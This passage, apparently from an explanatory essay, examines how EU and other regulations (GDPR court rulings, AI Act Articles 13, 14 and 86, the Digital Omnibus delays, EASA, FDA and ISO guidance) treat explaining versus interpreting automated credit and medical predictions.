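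The Austrian court hadn't asked about "the significance and the envisaged consequences", so the ruling leaves largely open what that phrase covers. The judges noted that the logic is "only part of the information" people can request, so explaining it doesn't fulfil the duty to explain the significance and consequences. They also cited EU guidelines under which information about consequences should include "real, tangible examples". For a credit score, an example might be that people with similar scores often have to pay a deposit.

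CK's case also shows why explaining what a result means can't replace explaining how it was produced. "Very good credit standing" is easy to understand, and she could have used it to predict how a phone company would treat her. According to the Austrian court, however, the assessment that counted had the opposite result. The Court of Justice held that if there were two different results, the firm had to explain the difference.

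It also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give that information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. This partly addresses Rudin's worry that users can't tell whether an explanation is wrong, since an official can compare it with the real system on their behalf.

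The right applies only to decisions "based solely on automated processing". In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A decision by a doctor who sees 8.3% and then makes up their own mind would normally fall outside the rule. The text may change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* described them as still under negotiation.

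### Using an output "appropriately" under the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, developers must make systems classed as high-risk transparent enough for the organisations that use them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (Article 13). The people who oversee these systems must be able to "correctly interpret" the output and to decide not to follow it (Article 14).

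This part of the law comes closest to addressing what an output means for a decision. Doctors who had the throat model's weights but not its thresholds could not use an output of 8.3% appropriately. A screen that showed only the thresholds might meet the requirement in most cases, but it would fail in a case like the pneumonia model, where using the prediction appropriately depended on knowing what the model had learned about asthma.

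Article 13 also treats explaining and interpreting as separate matters. A system's instructions must describe, where applicable, its ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output". A different item on the same list covers information that helps people interpret the output. But the Act doesn't define "explain" or "interpret". Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert (2022), in *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities*, noticed this gap in the Commission's draft and warned that developers might find it hard to comply. They also examined ten existing EU laws that require transparency and found that none defined the term.

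Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions the "interpretation tools and methods available", which many computer scientists would take to mean SHAP or LIME. A supplier could therefore cite the Act to defend a screen that shows only SHAP scores.

Article 86 lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of some decisions that affect them. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the affected person believes the decision significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

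Article 86 of the EU AI Act is mainly about how a decision was made, including the part people played. Suppose a loan officer sees the score of 45, reads the applicant's file and refuses the loan. The bank would have to describe how much the score influenced the officer and what else counted. SHAP scores for the 45 would not cover the officer's part, and advice to pay off the credit card would describe almost none of the process. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it will mainly be useful in cases like this one, where the GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions may not help.

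### Which duties the EU postponed

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the duties in Articles 13 and 14, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law covers, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Credit assessment belongs to the first group, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A throat-infection app that counts as a medical device would probably belong to the second.

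Article 86 applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The amended Article 113, which sets the dates, delays Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. This delay covers Articles 13 and 14, which are in Section 2, but not Article 86, which is in the ninth chapter.

It is less clear how useful the right is so far. Article 86 refers to "high-risk" systems, and the rule for classifying systems as high-risk is in Section 1, which the EU did postpone. A bank could argue that no system is officially high-risk before December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 identifies the systems by reference to a list in an annex, and that lawmakers would have postponed the article if they had wanted to.

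If the applicant is right, banks already owe people an explanation of decisions based on these systems, but until the end of 2027 their suppliers don't have to provide the information that would help them give one. A bank that buys a scoring system now would be wise to require that information in the contract.

### Pilots, doctors and accident investigators

Safety regulators deal with a wider range of people. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) lists eight groups who may want an explanation, including patients, clinicians, regulators, accident investigators, courts and insurers. It also distinguishes between explanations needed before a prediction, at the same time and afterwards. A pilot may have only seconds to understand an explanation, whereas an investigator can spend months reconstructing the computation.

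The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, makes a similar division in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. One kind of explainability is for the engineers who develop a system and the people who examine its behaviour after a flight, including accident investigators. The other, "operational" kind is for pilots, air traffic controllers and other users during their work, and its explanations must reach them at the right time and in suitable detail.

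This resembles Broniatowski's division between the needs of developers and users, but EASA calls both kinds explainability and defines it as understanding how a system produces its results. For instance, a warning that a system is less reliable in fog could count as operational explainability. Broniatowski would call it interpretation if it was meant to tell the pilot to take over.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also has one main concept, explainability. Principles it published in 2024 with its Canadian and British counterparts define this as the degree to which people can understand a device's logic. "Logic" covers both how the device reached a result and the basis for a recommendation, so the definition combines the two senses of "why". The principles use a broader term, transparency, for communicating other information that people need, such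 as a device's intended use and performance.

A US statute exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The aim is to keep them from relying mainly on the software. A doctor could see the basis for the throat model's 8.3% in its weights, but would also need to see the 20% threshold and the benefits and harms behind it to review the recommendation not to prescribe. For software that recommends an action, this condition seems to require showing both how the prediction was produced and what it means.

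International standards bodies use both "explainability" and "interpretability" but don't separate them as NIST does. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification from 2025, has both words in its title, but its stated purpose is to help people meet "explainability objectives". The same bodies' general vocabulary for AI defines explainability as a system expressing the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. A note adds that this should answer the question "why?" without trying to prove that the system chose the best action. The definition therefore covers the cause of an output but not its justification.

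### Would separate terms make the rules easier to test?

Broniatowski hopes that separate terms would make compliance easier to measure. The rules above give that hope some support, because an inspector would have to check them in quite different ways.

| Duty | Who receives the answer | Main question | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Refused applicant | How, in part | Whether the stated factors match those the lender scored |
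| GDPR, "logic involved" | Person subject to the decision | How | Whether the account is true and the person can use it to contest the decision |
| GDPR, "consequences" | Person subject to the decision | What it means, in part | Whether the person knows what could happen to them |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Organisation using the system, and its staff | What it means, with some of how | Whether trained users choose the right action in test cases |
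| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | How, including the human part | Whether the account covers the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

An inspector can check a Regulation B notice against the lender's records without interviewing applicants. Checking whether doctors use a prediction appropriately requires an experiment with doctors, because records don't contain that information. A standard that used one term and one test for both explainability and interpretability would probably miss one of them.

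A rule is easier to test when regulators have specified what compliance requires, even if it doesn't use separate terms for explainability and interpretability. Regulation B contains neither term, but it is the easiest of these rules to check because the CFPB has specified what the reasons must match and how a lender may select them. Article 13 is among the hardest, although it uses "interpret" in nearly NIST's sense, because nobody has specified what counts as success. Lawmakers who adopted Broniatowski's terms would still have to choose the users, the decisions and the standard for passing.

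Another objection is that the analysis should start from people's purposes, not from the terms. McDermid and colleagues begin with purposes such as contesting a decision or giving informed consent, and then ask which method would serve them. Kiseleva and colleagues similarly divide duties in healthcare by who owes what to whom. Developers have to understand their own systems, doctors need enough information from developers to use them, and patients need enough from doctors to consent to treatment. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly when it derived CK's right from her need to contest the decision. On this view, a judge should ask what the person needs the information for, whether it is called an explanation or an interpretation.

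This seems right as an account of how courts decide cases. A person's need also explains why applicants may need different information about the same refusal, depending on whether they want to challenge it or qualify next time. But a judge who has identified the need must still decide whether a particular document meets it, and the distinction between explainability and interpretability helps with that decision. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs a true account of how the lender reached it, which clear advice can't replace. Yet even an accurate list of factors may not show an applicant what to change to qualify next time.

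Neither approach deals with a gap in the rules. McDermid and colleagues point out that methods such as SHAP describe a model but don't justify acting on it, and that people have to answer for the choices they made when they built it. The invented lender made one such choice when it set its pass mark at 60, based on how it weighs the profit from good loans against the losses from bad ones. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to defend that number, and the Court of Justice's "procedure and principles" may or may not cover it. An applicant with 45 points could receive an accurate notice, correct data and sound advice, and still have no right to know why the pass mark is 60.
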